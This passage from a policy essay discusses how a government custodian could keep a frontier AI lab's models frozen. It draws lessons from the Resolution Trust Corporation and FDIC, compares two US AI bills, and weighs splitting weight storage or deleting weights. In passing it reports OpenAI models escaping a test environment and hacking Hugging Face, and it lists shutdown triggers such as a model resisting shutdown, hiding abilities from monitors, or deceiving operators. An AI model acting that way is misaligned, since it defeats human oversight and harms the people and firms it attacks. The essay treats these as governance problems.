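An arm's-length body with the same commercial mandate could make a freeze harder to keep in place. It would protect the custodian from ministers who wanted the models off, but leave it with a duty to make money from those models. Independence would help only if the custodian's task were to maintain the freeze.

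### A closing date and an open policy aim

Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) in August 1989 to close insolvent savings and loan associations and sell their assets. It set a closing date for the RTC and later moved it up by a year, to 31 December 1995. The RTC closed on time, having dealt with 747 institutions. Its remaining assets, debts and duties passed to the FDIC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation* (2008).

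Congress also had a hold over the RTC through its funding. The RTC started with about $50 billion and eventually needed about $105 billion, so it had to keep asking Congress for more. In 1991 Congress used one of those requests to reorganize the RTC's management.

Congress also required the RTC to support affordable housing by offering suitable houses and apartment buildings to people on low or moderate incomes, or to organizations that would house them. GAO's *Affordable Housing Disposition* (1994) pointed out that this aim could compete with the RTC's duty to recover as much money as possible.

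Families could buy a house if they earned no more than 115 percent of the local median income and agreed to live in it for at least a year. Buyers of apartment buildings had to reserve at least 35 percent of the units for poorer households, generally for 40 years or more. At first a house had to sell for at least 95 percent of its appraised value. The RTC's oversight board lowered the minimum to 80 percent in October 1990, and Congress removed it the following March.

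By 30 June 1994 the RTC had sold 21,327 single-family properties through the program for $584 million, or about $27,000 each, and 673 apartment properties for $767 million. The FDIC's *Managing the Crisis* puts the final total at 109,141 homes and the added cost at $135 million, or about $1,240 per home. The true cost was higher, because that figure leaves out how much the restrictions reduced sale prices, which the RTC did not record.

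This was clearly policy use, but Congress had voted for it and anyone could count the homes. The long-term promises to reserve apartments for eligible households were harder to enforce than the sales. GAO reported in 1994 that eligible households occupied only 45 percent of the reserved apartments, although the data were incomplete. For 113 apartment properties, the RTC either could not find the deed restrictions or had to correct them. The RTC had only about a year left, so it relied on state agencies to enforce restrictions that would last for decades. Owners paid these agencies an annual fee for the work, so monitoring could continue after the RTC closed.

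The FDIC ran a smaller housing program with separate funding from Congress, so that it would not draw on deposit insurance money. The law also protected the FDIC from claims by a failed bank's creditors and shareholders that the program had reduced their returns. Separate funding made the program's cost clear but also made it easy to cancel. In August 1995 Congress took back $11.3 million of that year's $15 million, and the program effectively ended after housing 2,933 households.

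### What Congress has proposed for AI

American lawmakers have got as far as two bills on emergency powers over AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to shut down a model after a serious incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

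Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and require the department to develop options for dealing with AI that exceeds human abilities, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill itself would not nationalize anything.

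| | AI Kill Switch Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main power | Order a shutdown after an incident | Test advanced systems, and ban the release of any whose developer won't cooperate |
| Who holds the weights | The company, which must preserve them | The company, which must hand them to the Energy Department on request |
| Who runs the company | Its own managers | Its own managers |
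| Rule for a restart | None | None |
| End date | None for a shutdown order | The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |

The Kill Switch bill would let a company ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress would get a report on the incident and the order, but no one outside the department would have to approve a restart.

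A long shutdown might also allow a lab to argue that the bill no longer applied to it. The bill covers companies that sell access to a powerful model and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lab whose models had been off for that whole year would have no such revenue. The department could update the definition by rule, but it would have to anticipate the problem.

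The fines may be too small as well. Defying a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day, about a ninth of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has more support among people who want AI development to stop or slow down. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomes the bill as a foundation for governing the technology. But the Energy Department would be an odd place to lock up weights, since it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers, and could find uses for almost any model it received.

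Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. Roll Call reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI (*AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator Sanders's bill for a public stake in AI companies would add to the pressure for a restart because, according to Wu's *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026), it aims to send annual payments to every American.

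### Writing a freeze into law

A law for a frozen lab could name the freeze as the custodian's purpose, instead of making the firm "sound and solvent". It could state that lost income is no reason to restart, and protect the custodian from lawsuits by the owners over that loss, much as the FDIC's housing law did. The owners might still be entitled to compensation from the government. A custodian who ran the models anyway would be acting outside its powers, and under *Collins* a court could intervene.

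But someone has to bring the case. Fannie Mae's shareholders sued because the custodian's policy cost them money, whereas a frozen lab's shareholders would gain from a restart. Members of the public could rarely show the kind of personal injury American courts require. Without a body that has both the right and the duty to object, nobody would enforce even a clear mandate.

Requiring a legislative vote would be a stronger barrier to a restart, depending on what happens if there is no vote. If the president may restart the models unless Congress objects, Congress would have to pass a law to stop it, and probably override a veto. If the models stay off until Congress approves a restart, disagreement in Congress keeps them off. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses the second approach for a smaller question. The Energy Department could propose a new definition of the systems the law covers, but the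 definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution.

End dates raise the same problem. When the RTC reached its closing date, another agency could finish its work, but an end date for the freeze would be a restart date for the models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators could end a three-year freeze by blocking its renewal, or keep a freeze with no end date in place by blocking its repeal. A compromise would be to set a date on which the custodian must report and Congress must vote, with the models staying off if the vote fails.

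An outside regulator could decide technical questions better than Congress could. But its consent would be a weaker check if the president could dismiss both the regulator and the custodian, because the same administration would then give both approvals.

The lab's bills may threaten the freeze more than any of this. Guarding files is cheap, but a lab like Anthropic would still owe large sums for computing. Section 4617 lets FHFA cancel burdensome contracts of a company in its care and pay only limited damages. A lab's custodian with the same power could cancel most of the computing contracts, which would remove much of the financial pressure to restart but also make a later restart slower and more expensive. Congress could fund the remaining costs several years in advance, or charge them to rival AI companies, which would gain the frozen lab's customers. The FDIC already considers who benefited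 when it decides how much each bank pays toward a systemic-risk rescue.

Publishing reasons would help most against small exceptions to the freeze. The custodian could publish how many people had used a model, for how long and for what general purpose, and give classified details to a few members of Congress. DeMarco's experience suggests that opponents will use whatever the custodian publishes. But secrecy would make an exception for one agency much harder to reverse.

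The weights should also be stored outside the agency that wants to use them. One body could store them encrypted, with no computers able to run them, while another held the key. The agency would then need both to agree before it got access. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, argues for this kind of division more generally. He expects the US government to take tight control of leading AI systems, and wants power split between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outsiders. Separate storage would fail if anyone else still had a copy.

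### Should a freeze be hard to undo?

Elected governments should be able to change course, and a freeze that nobody could lift would let one government decide for all later ones. Northern Rock's first plan was failing when the Treasury abandoned it, and a law that forced the bank to keep shrinking could have made the recession worse. If lifting the freeze required a vote, an elected government could still change its mind, but it would have to do so openly and persuade some people outside the executive.

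Rigid rules can also block uses that almost everyone would want. The legal scholar Kress considers the least-cost rule well-intentioned but criticizes it for making regulators ignore other aims, such as avoiding harmful mergers. A 2025 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the FDIC choose a more expensive option to avoid making the largest banks larger. For a frozen lab, the most likely equivalent is a request to find flaws in hospital or power-grid software before attackers do.

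A narrow exception could meet that need. For example, the law might let named staff run a model for 30 days on a named task if the custodian and a separate safety body both approve, with a public report afterward. The systemic-risk exception shows that such a procedure can work within a weekend, but also that officials can stretch an exception in a crisis. The law would therefore have to limit what the exception covers as well as who approves it.

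No ordinary law can protect a freeze from a legislature that wants to end it. Britain's Parliament passed its emergency steel act in a single Saturday, and it could lift a freeze as quickly. Congress is usually slower, but it approved the $700 billion bank rescue of 2008 about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. If voters feared a Chinese model or a wave of cyberattacks, requiring a legislative vote might delay a restart by only days. The legal restraints would work better against gradual exceptions and pressure from a single agency than against a sudden change in public opinion.

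### Deleting the weights

A government that wanted to rule out a restart could delete the weights. The US Federal Trade Commission set some precedent in 2021 when it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A leading lab's models would be far more valuable. The Kill Switch bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and the owners would want much more than that in compensation.

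Deletion would also destroy investigators' best evidence. If a model had deceived its operators or attacked another company, researchers would want to run it under controlled conditions to find out why. The Kill Switch bill would require a company to preserve the weights after a shutdown order, which would rule out deletion, at least at first. The public would also lose any defensive use of the model, while any thief or foreign government that already had a copy would keep it.

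Smallpox presents a similar choice. After the disease was eradicated, one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia kept the last known stocks of the virus. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed destroying them, largely because some researchers wanted live virus for work on drugs and vaccines. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported rebuilding a related virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered from a company, which suggests that smallpox could be recreated even if the stocks were destroyed.

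Deleting a model would be final in the same limited sense. That model would be gone, but a lab that kept its data, code and staff could train another like it, probably at lower cost as methods improved. To prevent that, the government would have to destroy the training data and code too, and it still couldn't erase what the staff knew.

Deletion makes most sense when the main fear is theft, the model has little defensive value, and investigators have finished with it. Before then, the custodian could destroy every copy except one or two in separate, offline storage. This would remove many of the opportunities for theft or secret use, and still let a later government reverse the freeze if it turned out to be a mistake.
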